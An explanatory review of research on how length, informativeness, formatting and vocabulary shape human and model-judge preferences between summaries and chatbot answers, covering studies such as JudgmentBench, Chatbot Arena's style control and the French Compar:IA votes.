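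A fairer comparison, "same purpose" against an average label, gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the Reddit choices. Comparing no hallucinated facts with many gives odds of 5.6 to 1. These figures are rough because an average label isn't exactly neutral, but they suggest the opposite order from the ranking.

A label can also get credit for the effect of another label that appears in the same summaries. In the example with three invented labels, if the 30 clear summaries in the last row were also long and the labellers made the same choices, every win of "clear" over "false" in that row would also count as a win for "long". The odds of "long" beating "false" would rise from 2 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, even though length still had no effect on the labellers' choices. The regression described in the previous section would correctly give length a weight of zero, because it adds up the effects of the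 labels in each summary before comparing the two summaries.

Real labels are correlated in this way. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries tend to reuse little of the source, and that summaries rated well for purpose, clarity, style and fluency also tend to have no hallucinated or off-focus facts. They tested the method with meaningless random labels, and none ranked among the strongest or weakest. But random labels aren't correlated with good or bad qualities, so the test doesn't address the problem of correlated labels.

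In the news data, a summary's length is linked to which model wrote it. The ranking doesn't include the strength of that model, and OpenAI's sources differed greatly in both length and quality. Summaries by a model trained on Reddit posts and never on news averaged 127 characters and scored 4.41 out of 7, while the articles' opening sentences averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23. Much of the 16.5 in the table above may therefore reflect how well each source suited the task.

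Length still has some effect among summaries from the same source. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that the score rose by 0.3 to 1.28 points per extra 100 characters for sources whose summaries averaged under 200 characters, and by 0.14 to 0.37 points for those averaging 300 or more. Readers of very short news summaries apparently wanted longer ones, and extra length helped less once they had a few sentences.

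Length had less opportunity to affect preferences on Reddit because OpenAI kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, and asked its models for summaries of fewer than 48. Controlling for length in a regression still lowered the win rate of OpenAI's best model against the human summaries by about five percentage points, to around 65%.

GPT-4's errors add further noise. If it labels the focus of a fact correctly 83% of the time and its errors are independent, it labels every fact correctly in only 39% of summaries with five facts. The published checks also leave out purpose, clarity, style and fluency, the four strongest labels in the Reddit choices. GPT-4 may well label a summary as not serving the post's purpose because the summary is poor in general, so "same purpose" could partly measure overall quality.

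Finally, the summaries are old. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's whole release, counts 177,467 usable comparisons of summaries from 81 sources, including human writers. The models all date from 2020 or earlier and have 1.3 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Today's models make fewer gross errors, so the labels at the bottom of the ranking should decide fewer choices.

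### When the summaries got better

The first human studies of GPT-3 already show this change. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions with BRIO, which was trained on large collections of news summaries, and T0, which was trained on many tasks, including summarisation. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 BBC articles, three people picked the best and worst of the three summaries. The researchers told them to check the facts but didn't define a good summary.

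By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. The runners-up were best for 36% and 30%. The reasons people gave for choosing a summary as the worst resembled the factors at the bottom of Hu and colleagues' news ranking. On the CNN articles, they complained that T0's summaries were short, missed key points and included irrelevant details such as long quotations. On the BBC articles, the main complaint about BRIO was misleading or incorrect information. These reasons weakly support the view that off-focus content counts against a news summary.

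Length explained very little of the preference for GPT-3's summaries, which were about nine words longer on average than BRIO's. The correlation between how much longer GPT-3's summary was than the next best model's and how many more votes it received was only 0.17 across the CNN articles and 0.02 across the BBC articles (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Goyal and colleagues thought GPT-3's summaries contained slightly less information per word and were easier to read.

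Agreement was low even though GPT-3 was the clear favourite. The three people unanimously picked it for fewer than 30% of the articles, and the second-placed model got at least one vote for more than 60%.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, removed the difference in length. They paid freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words and got GPT-3 to write summaries of the same length by asking for 25 words, because it kept overshooting. Six annotators each judged the same 100 pairs. GPT-3 copied long passages from the articles, while the freelancers mostly used their own words.

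Neither the freelancers' summaries nor GPT-3's were preferred overall. Agreement between annotators on the overall choice was 0.07 on a coefficient similar to kappa, barely better than chance. Agreement on which summary contained more facts was 0.32. Individual annotators had fairly consistent preferences, but these didn't always match how they wrote. One freelancer, who rarely copied when writing, preferred GPT-3's summaries 57% of the time.

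This result casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' finding that copying in long runs was among the ten strongest labels in their news data. With length matched, Zhang and colleagues found no general preference for the summaries that copied more. Copying may have done well in the OpenAI data because the longest and best-rated type of summary there was the article's opening sentences, copied word for word. Errors had also become rarer by the time of Zhang and colleagues' study. Crowdworkers in the same study judged 98% of GPT-3's summaries faithful to the article, compared with 64% of the reference summaries that came with the datasets.

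Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths because *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) had shown that length distorts human evaluations of summaries. People who judge a summary from the article alone must decide which points are important, so their own preferences, including one for longer summaries, can affect their judgments. In the 2022 study, annotators instead split a reference summary into atomic facts and marked which of them the new summary contained. The score was the share of facts found. According to *PreSumm* (2025), the resulting dataset, RoSE, holds more than 22,000 such annotations of summaries by 28 systems.

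The checklist leaves little room for personal taste, but it makes the score depend on what the reference includes. If the reference omits a key point, as the CNN highlights often did, a summary gets no credit for including it. The basic score also has no penalty for length, since an extra sentence can add a match but never remove one.

### Studies from 2026

The largest recent comparison conflicts with both the preference for length and the tie between GPT-3 and the freelancers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rank a human summary against summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The material included very long documents, groups of related articles, and legal texts in many languages. The human summary ranked above each model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

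The workers also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on separate criteria. Human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. They were also shorter relative to the source than the models' summaries. The workers still preferred the human summaries, apparently because they contained more of what readers wanted.

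Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found models equal or superior to human writers because raters giving a single overall verdict can overlook missing content when a summary is fluent. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own ranking is also an overall verdict and the human summaries won it easily. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness in the same task may have led the workers to give them more weight in the ranking. The material was also harder, since summarizing a very long document requires many more decisions about what to include than writing a 50-word summary of a news story, where a skilled writer has little room to do better than a model.

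Liu and colleagues' work also exposes a flaw in how Hu and colleagues counted hallucinated facts. Hu's team had GPT-4 mark any statement missing from the source as hallucinated, even if it was true. Liu's team found that human writers more often add such statements deliberately, as background, while models more often make them up. On summaries of scientific papers for general readers, the human-written summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge. Counting helpful background together with made-up facts will therefore understate how much readers dislike made-up facts.

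A smaller experiment also found that annotators can prefer less coherent summaries. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) tested a method that builds a summary from sentences taken from several drafts. In 100 blind comparisons on CNN and Daily Mail articles, annotators preferred the assembled summary 61 times and an ordinary summary by the same model 26 times. The assembled summaries scored slightly lower for coherence, probably because their sentences came from different drafts, but higher for consistency, relevance, clarity and conciseness. The experiment can't show which of these four advantages decided the votes.

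Readers of research summaries want a balance of plain language and technical detail. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts written by a person and edited by a language model, compared with 27–28% each for purely human and purely model-written ones. Participants praised the edited versions for balancing clarity with technical depth. Most of the lead came from one experimental group, where 55% chose the edited version, so the overall figure may depend on how the researchers presented the texts.

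The right balance also depends on the reader. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) collected 420 choices by 20 people between summaries of research papers. Summaries tailored to the reader won 62.2% of one set of comparisons but only 46.5% of another, a difference the study attributes to the strength of the model that wrote them. Standard automatic measures, which count the words a summary shares with a reference, hardly predicted the choices. The best one reached an agreement of 0.117 with the readers, on the same scale as the 0.07 above.

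## Length and informativeness

In many of the summary studies, readers preferred the text that was both longer and more informative, so they may have wanted more words or more information. Separating these explanations is a bigger problem when voters compare chatbot answers, which aren't limited to 50 words.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, its regression controlled for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Of these, length had by far the largest weight.

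| Factor | Weight, formatting factors only | Weight, all four factors | Increase in win odds, all four factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 28% |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 3% |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 2% |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 2% |

When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, people prefer one that is longer by a typical margin 56% of the time. They would prefer one that has more lists, headings and bold type combined, also by a typical margin, only 52% of the time.

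The adjustment substantially changed the ranks of some well-known models. Four of the five below were tied for sixth place before it.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

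LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall when the ranking controlled for both length and formatting. On a subset of hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tied for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

Controlling for formatting lifted Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger weight. A model's rank depends on both the weight of a factor and how far the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that factor. Opus probably wrote answers of fairly ordinary length with unusually little formatting.

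Style control has since become routine. The site changed its name again in early 2026, from LMArena to Arena. LLM Reference, a website that tracks leaderboards, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view of Arena's text leaderboard in late October 2026. LMArena's free software package *Arena-Rank* contains the extended Bradley–Terry model behind these rankings, so anyone can inspect the calculation. According to Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company has recorded every change of method since July 2025 in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control in a competing ranking.

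LMArena has also announced work on splitting preferences into more components, including tone, helpfulness and emotional resonance. These will be harder to measure than headings, which a program can count.

Adjusting for length can also lower scores for completeness, as with OpenAI's news summaries. GPT-4o mini's fall from sixth to eleventh after the adjustment could mean that voters had overrated wordy answers, or that the adjustment penalised the model's answers for including more information.

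### Making the weaker legal document longer

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose between documents whose quality the researchers had set in advance. Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write each piece of legal work at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Their prompt applied the level to six qualities at once, including completeness, precision and analytical depth. They also told the model to be concise and not to pad.

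The better documents were still longer. An excellent document typically had twice as many words as an intermediate one, and the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, so they also chose the longer document about two-thirds of the time.

To pull length and quality apart, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs they had judged before. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one at the same quality setting and at greater length. If the excellent document had $w_E$ words and the weaker one had $w_B$, the target for the new version was

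$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

If the excellent document has 2,000 words and the weaker one has 1,000, the target length for the weaker document is 3,000 words. This keeps the gap at 1,000 words but makes the weaker document the longer one. The researchers kept the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document.

| Pair | Judgments | Excellent document won before | Excellent document won after |
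|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the change, lawyers chose the longer, nominally weaker document 56.3% of the time. The excellent document's win rate fell by 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 11.3 to 41.1). The interval is wide because only 12 people took part.

If length had made no difference, the win rate would have stayed near 70.3%. If length had been the only thing that mattered, it would have fallen to 29.7%, the mirror image of the original figure. Yang and colleagues estimated the share of each by assuming that length helped the excellent document before the change exactly as much as it hurt it afterwards:

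$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the lawyers' preference associated with length, and $Q$ is the rest. $L$ is half of the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. On this estimate, length accounts for 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent documents originally beat chance, and they would win 57.0% of the time at equal length. The confidence interval for length's share is 44% to 94%.

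The assumption of symmetry is doubtful because a 1,000-word difference is relatively smaller between longer documents. The measure that LMSYS uses, which divides the difference in length by the sum of the lengths, is 0.33 for documents of 1,000 and 2,000 words but 0.20 for documents of 2,000 and 3,000. If the effect of length shrank in proportion, length would account for 16.7 of the 20.3 points, or 82%.

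Yang and colleagues say that none of these estimates isolates a length bias, for two reasons. First, a longer document may contain more useful analysis. A 3,000-word "intermediate" memo might cover an exception that the 2,000-word "excellent" memo leaves out, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is responding to its content, not its length. Second, rewriting a document to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways. If Claude added repetition to lengthen a memo, for example, the lawyers may have rated the new version lower for it, and the experiment would then understate the effect of length.

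In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the two documents differed in length by at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by 962 words or more. The rate peaked at 70.7% for differences in between, but the researchers found no clear trend. They suggest that lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

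### Padding and detail in image descriptions

Length is easier to separate from information in descriptions of pictures, because the picture limits what there is to say. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) call one description more specific than another if it is true of fewer possible images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it rules out large ones.

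They took 5,000 photographs that each had five short descriptions by different people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lengthen one description of each photograph in two ways. For the padded version, the model had to repeat the same facts in more words. For the detailed version, it combined the facts from all five descriptions.

In one example, the original describes three girls playing a video game together. The detailed version adds that they are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels. The padded version describes "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity of playing".

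Thirty participants each saw 30 images, each with two descriptions, and picked the description they would want if they couldn't see the image. The researchers selected padded and detailed descriptions of matching length. The odds that a participant chose a description were about four times as high for a detailed version as for a padded one. Because participants chose exactly one description from each pair, this means they chose the detailed version in roughly two pairs out of three. They also preferred the detailed versions to the short originals after the regression controlled for length.

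In a second experiment, people saw the same kinds of pairs but were asked to choose the more specific description. Descriptions chosen in this experiment also tended to be chosen in the first, although the correlation was low (0.21). Neither word frequency nor a standard readability score predicted which descriptions people preferred.

Kapur and colleagues conclude that human preferences depend on specificity, not length. Their experiment supports the claim about specificity better than the claim about length, because the instructions warned participants that "some descriptions might be long but still contain less information than shorter ones" and asked them to take this into account. The researchers added the warning because annotators often save effort by judging on length. The result therefore shows what people choose after being told not to trust length, and Arena voters get no such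 warning.

The padding had other faults besides adding no information. One padded description of a man eating a hot dog explains what a hot dog is, which is irrelevant to the photograph. Others are stiff in a way that a readability formula based on word and sentence length can't detect. Some participants may have voted against the padded descriptions because of their wording.

Kapur and colleagues also measured specificity automatically, which bears on why people might trust length. A program scored how well each description fitted each of the 5,000 photographs, including its own, then ranked the photographs by score. If a description were perfectly specific, its own photograph would rank first. On average, the correct photograph ranked 12th for the detailed versions, 27th for the originals and 34th for the padded versions.

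Longer descriptions were more specific among the human-written originals, but not among the padded versions or the descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly from the photographs. Asking the model to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and slightly more specific, whereas a limit of 200 characters made them less specific than the concise ones. Readers who have learned from human writing that longer texts are usually more informative may be applying a rule that works less well on text from a language model.

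However, the automatic measure does not account for relevance. A red roof in the background can identify a photograph better than the person in the foreground, even if a reader wants to know about the person. Informative content must therefore be useful to the reader as well as specific.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to give the distinction between words and information a mathematical form. (They are a different team from the Hu and Song who wrote *DecipherPref*.) They split the quality of a response into two parts:

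$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $z$ is the response and $e$ is the judge. $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the response. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, which normally grows with length.

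They define information mass as conditional entropy. In general, conditional entropy measures how unpredictable one thing remains once another is known, in this case the response once the instruction is known. Hu and colleagues calculated it with a formula that John von Neumann developed for quantum mechanics and that later researchers applied to language models:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

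The values $\lambda_i$ come from a matrix that represents the text numerically. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the text's variation that lies in one direction. $H$ is 0 when all the variation lies in one direction and $\log 4$, or about 1.39, when it is spread equally over four. Repeating the whole text doubles the word count but adds no new direction, so $H$ stays the same.

The formula gives more varied responses a higher information mass, whether or not the variety is useful. In the Everest example, a tip on cooking pasta at altitude could add as much information mass as an explanation of air pressure. Information mass is therefore broader than informativeness, which counts only relevant content.

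The main experiments used GPT-4 rather than people as the judge. The judge compared answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public test set, with answers that the same version of GPT-4 had written without special prompting. Ordinary GPT-4 answers therefore score 50%.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues kept information mass roughly constant and changed desirability. Win rates fell well below 50% for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive, or full of broad, unrelated detail. Pasting the same answer three times also lowered its win rate, so this judge didn't reward length as such.

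In another experiment, GPT-4 was asked for either concise or detailed answers, which changed the answers' information mass. The concise answers won 16.0% of their comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%.

A separate human study tested some of the same answers. Its 25 participants were researchers and other technology industry professionals who knew language models well, so their preferences may not be typical. They compared each answer with the usual GPT-4 reference, which averaged 364 words, and with another GPT-4 reference in the same length band as the answer (up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000).

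| Answers tested | GPT-4 judge, usual reference | People, usual reference | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 46.1% | 42.0% |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the GPT-4 judge did. When the references were of similar length, the lead of GPT-4's detailed answers fell by about half, from 11.6 points above 50% to 6.0. That is somewhat less than the 66% that Yang and colleagues attributed to length in their legal documents. Neither figure separates the effect of length from that of information, because longer references also contain more information.

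Llama's concise answers did almost as badly against short references as against long ones, so their main problem can't have been that the references were much longer. Llama is a weaker model, and some of its concise answers may have been too brief even for the shortest band.

People in this group preferred detailed answers to concise ones. Their choices don't test the split into desirability and information mass, because participants gave only an overall preference and the prompts for "concise" and "detailed" answers may have changed more than the amount of information.

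Splitting quality into desirability and information mass also has a conceptual problem. Desirability includes everything else that affects acceptance, so almost any result can fit the equation. When very long answers began to lose, Hu and colleagues suggested that excessive length had made them less desirable, for instance by making them less consistent. But then desirability depends on length, which contradicts its definition. The two terms help sort the possible causes of a preference, but the experiments don't establish that quality is their sum.

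### How the effect changes as answers grow

Hu and colleagues created the references of different lengths by having GPT-4 answer all 805 instructions five times, once in each length band. They also had the GPT-4 judge compare these answers with the usual reference, which shows how the judge's preferences changed as answers from the same model got longer.

| Average length of answer | Win rate | Change per 100 extra words | Information mass |
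|---|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | – | 0.506 |
| 355 words | 47.3% | +12.7 points | 0.576 |
| 541 words | 62.6% | +8.2 points | 0.605 |
| 708 words | 71.2% | +5.1 points | 0.622 |
| 913 words | 67.0% | −2.1 points | 0.635 |

Short answers did much worse, and each additional 100 words helped less than the last. Beyond about 700 words, extra length hurt. The flattening is clear, but the drop beyond 700 words is less certain, because with 805 questions chance alone could easily shift the difference between two of these figures by two points.

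Information mass rose through every band, including the last, so the judge must have marked down the longest answers for something else, perhaps digression or inconsistency. GPT-4 had to write at least 800 words whatever the question, and many questions don't need that many.

Human data support the first part of the curve. The technology professionals picked concise GPT-4 answers over the usual reference only 10.8% of the time. Extra length also helped short outputs more than long ones in the French Compar:IA votes and in OpenAI's news summaries. The evidence that people turn against very long answers is weaker, because the curve above comes from a model judge and an analysis that gives length a single weight can't detect a turning point.

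Extra length most plausibly loses votes when it adds off-subject content. *DecipherPref* found that off-focus facts were among the features most strongly linked to losing, and the GPT-4 judge rejected answers full of unrelated detail even when their information mass was normal.

Hu and colleagues give one example in which people and the judge disagreed. The task was to decide whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. The judge chose a reply of roughly 600 words, while people preferred one of about 200. A verdict and perhaps a reason would have answered the question, but most of the longer reply was general discussion of context and intent. The researchers picked this case to show the judge's weakness, so we can't infer from it how often such disagreements occur.

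All of this is consistent with readers weighing what they learn from an answer against the time and attention it takes to read. The most important points usually come first, so later sentences add less but take about as much effort to read. If someone asks for the boiling point of water on Everest, the temperature is very useful, the reason is somewhat useful, and the fifth paragraph is probably not worth reading. A contract review would be much longer before more text stopped being worth reading. If this explanation is right, a positive average weight for length, like the one in Arena's votes, would mean that the longer answer hadn't passed that point in most comparisons.

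### A sign of completeness or a bias?

Length is a fair sign of completeness if readers prefer longer answers only because such answers usually tell them more, but the preference is a bias if it persists when the extra words add no information.

One argument for treating length as a fair sign of quality is that thorough work takes space. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal writing is often longer because it deals with edge cases, nuanced reasoning and small details. Travel advice also gets longer when it covers what to do if the train is cancelled. A reader who can't check every claim has good reason to take length as evidence of effort and coverage. If longer answers are better on average, subtracting the effect of length from a ranking makes the ranking worse.

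The lawyers' original choices also don't look like a mechanical preference for longer documents. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order of quality in 99.3% of pairs, but the lawyers matched it in only 66.9%, so they must have responded to other things as well. They chose the higher-level document, which was almost always the longer one, in 70.8% of the slower judgments and 64.9% of the faster ones. If they had used length mainly to save time, the faster judgments would probably have favoured longer documents more often than the slower ones did. But the lawyers set their own pace, so the slower judgments may have come from different people or involved different tasks.

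The argument for bias is that annotators may have read little of the text. The median legal comparison took 1.92 minutes. In the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps, the longer document had at least 962 extra words, which would take at least four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The lawyers saw each document in two different pairs, so they may already have known some of the text, but many of them must still have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons may have been fast partly because the lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer output.

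Other results also suggest that lawyers did not value length for its content. A gap of 1,000 words did not clearly sway them more than a gap of 200, though diminishing returns could also explain this. When the weaker document became the longer one, they chose it more often than not. Kapur and colleagues found that length is a poor guide to information in image descriptions. If the same is true of text from language models, readers who rely on length will sometimes reward padding.

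The evidence that people prefer informative outputs is stronger than the evidence that they prefer length itself. When descriptions were equally long, warned participants clearly preferred the more informative one. The best evidence for a length bias comes from the lawyers' second round of judgments, but the longer documents in that round may also have contained more useful analysis. It seems most likely that people look for content and fall back on length when checking the content would take too long.

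Experiments that vary length and information separately could settle how much each contributes.

| Pair shown to readers | If they want information | If they want length |
|---|---|---|
| Same relevant points, but one text is padded | They prefer the shorter text or split evenly | They prefer the padded text |
| Same length, but one text has more relevant points | They prefer the fuller text | They split evenly |
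| The shorter text has more relevant points | They prefer the shorter text | They prefer the longer text |

Kapur and colleagues' main comparison matches the middle row. Repeating it without the warning, and adding pairs from the top row, would show whether padding attracts readers who haven't been warned.

The legal experiment comes close to the bottom row, but only if the lengthened documents made fewer relevant points. *JudgmentBench* lists the points that a good answer to each task should cover. Someone could score the lengthened documents against those lists, although the lists distinguished poorly between quality levels in the original study. If the lengthened documents covered fewer points and the lawyers still preferred them, the bias explanation would be much stronger. If they covered more, the lawyers' choices would look reasonable.

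Researchers could also randomly give readers two or twenty minutes to compare the same pair of outputs. If a preference for padding disappeared with more time, readers would have been using length as a shortcut for judging quality, but if it remained, that would suggest that people simply like longer answers.

A voting site could run such tests on ordinary users. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (the version of the LMSYS post on Arena's own site), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Models usually add content when they add words, so to isolate the effect of length, a trial would have to show some voters an answer whose extra words only repeat earlier content.

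## Fluency, formatting and wording

Current models almost always write grammatical sentences in the major languages, so voters seldom have to choose between a fluent answer and a clumsy one. Two chatbot answers to the same question still often differ in length and content, and they vary a lot in bold type, headings, emoji, tone and word choice.

### Why grammar decides few votes

*DecipherPref* (Hu and colleagues) found that fluency was the fourth-strongest label in the Reddit choices, but the models that wrote those summaries date from 2020 or earlier. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides later data from stronger models. Its annotators scored 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including coherence, which overlaps with fluency. The answers in the team's earlier dataset, HelpSteer, all came from a single, weaker model.

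| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Standard deviation of coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Correlation between coherence and helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Extra helpfulness per point of coherence | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The last row is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of helpfulness (0.98 in the first dataset, 1.27 in the second) and divided by that of coherence. Losing a point of coherence went with a slightly larger loss of helpfulness in the newer data, but coherence predicted helpfulness less well. Fewer answers were incoherent, and the answers differed more in other ways, such as correctness. The two datasets use different prompts, and incoherent answers often have other faults, so we can't treat 0.97 as the penalty for incoherence alone.

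Other evidence suggests that bad grammar still greatly lowers an answer's ratings when it occurs. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) studied ratings by crowdworkers, experts and model judges, and found that answers with grammatical errors were rated lower than answers with factual errors.

Fluency also varies more when ratings cover more than a few well-served languages. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate answers in 47 language varieties, including some languages typed in Latin letters instead of their own script. Fluency averaged 4.01 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.11. The standard deviation for coherence in HelpSteer2, whose scale also has five points, was 0.65. Some of the variation in *MENLO* is between languages, though, so it can't explain a preference between two answers in the same language. The raters also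 judged each answer against a demanding standard, the writing of an expert native speaker. Even so, fluency had the highest average and the smallest standard deviation of the four qualities they rated, while tone had the lowest average (3.48) and the largest standard deviation (1.35).

### Rebuilding what French voters saw

Zilinskas and colleagues used the Compar:IA votes to examine presentation in much more detail. They kept one decisive vote per conversation, 137,293 in all, and analysed the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

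A visitor can vote after the first reply or after several, and 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote. The finished logs of those conversations include later replies that played no part in the choice. The researchers therefore rebuilt each model's text as it stood at the time of the vote, and measured formatting, length and language only in that text. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models write before their final answer.

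The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. All three columns control for model strength.

| Feature | Feature on its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
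| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The weights of headings and lists fall by about 60% when the regression includes the other formatting features, because answers with headings usually also have lists and bold type. Adding length and language then cuts the weight of bold type by almost half. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete language measurements, on which bold type starts at 20.4% rather than 19.0%. In an otherwise even contest, the 19.0% figure would mean a 54.3% chance of winning.

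The figure for bold rose from 11.0% to 29.1% when Zilinskas and colleagues left the model strengths out of the full regression. They also tested whether formatting features reinforce each other, for example whether bold counts for more in an answer that also has headings. None of the ten possible pairs showed a reliable effect of this kind.

### Vocabulary, readability and length

Varied vocabulary had a larger weight than any kind of formatting. The simplest measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total, but this ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. A 50-word answer might contain 40 different words, a ratio of 0.8. The same writer's 500-word answer might contain 220, a ratio of 0.44, even if every paragraph is as varied as the first.

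To avoid this, the researchers calculated the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the answer, and averaged the results. This moving average was almost unrelated to length. An answer whose average was one standard deviation higher had 16.8% higher odds of winning.

It's less clear what voters were responding to. The weight stayed between 11.7% and 13.3% when the researchers used a different measure of variety, ignored common words such as articles, or ignored capitalised words. Names alone therefore don't explain it, though technical terms might. Repetition might also explain it, because an answer that makes the same point three times reuses the same words. The measure may therefore partly capture how much the answer tells the reader. Rare words probably aren't attractive in themselves, since Hu and colleagues found that almost none of the labels for new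 or complex words in the older summaries ranked among the ten strongest or ten weakest.

The full regression also includes the simple ratio, with a weight of −26.3%, which Zilinskas and colleagues attribute to the ratio falling as responses get longer. Two overlapping measures with opposite signs can inflate each other's weights, so the 16.8% might be different without the simple ratio.

Readability made almost no difference. The researchers used three standard formulas based on word and sentence length. Two had weights of −0.8% and −3.7%, neither distinguishable from zero. The third had a weight of +3.4%, but the formulas overlap so much that the researchers didn't trust the result for any single one. Answers with a larger share of long sentences had 3.6% lower odds of being preferred. These formulas don't measure whether an explanation is clear, and two of the three were designed for English.

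The regression has no measure of fluency. In an earlier version of the data, the researchers estimated fluency from how predictable each word was to a French language model, but this added nothing beyond length and readability. They didn't repeat the test on the July 2026 votes.

In the full regression, length raised the odds by 8.3%, less than bold text did. That ranking depends on which other measures are in the model. Length had the largest weight when the model included only length and formatting, but its weight shrank after the language measures, some of which overlap with length, were added.

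Extra length counted for much less among longer answers, while vocabulary variety counted for more, at 16.5% compared with 4.5% for shorter answers. The typical answer was already 691 tokens long, and at that point readers may care less about getting more text than about whether it keeps adding something new.

Checks on how the votes were gathered support the figures for bold text and vocabulary variety better than the figure for length. Visitors chose the competing models in 19% of the votes. When the researchers used only random pairings, the figure was 12.4% for bold text and 16.0% for vocabulary variety, but the figure for length fell to 5.0%. The data don't identify voters, so nobody can check whether a few people cast many of the votes.

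### Bold matters less in longer conversations

About 11% of the votes came after two or more questions. In those votes, bold lost most of its weight. These figures come from the regression with length and language included:

| Factor | Vote after one question | Vote after several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

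When the regression includes only formatting, the figure for bold falls from 30.1% to 7.4%. The changes for length and vocabulary variety are small enough to be due to chance.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting works as a signal. Bold type shows voters where the main points are, which helps most when they have little else to judge by. After several turns, they have also seen whether each model follows instructions and responds well to corrections, so formatting would matter less. Voters notice vocabulary only by reading the responses, so there would be no reason for its influence to fade.

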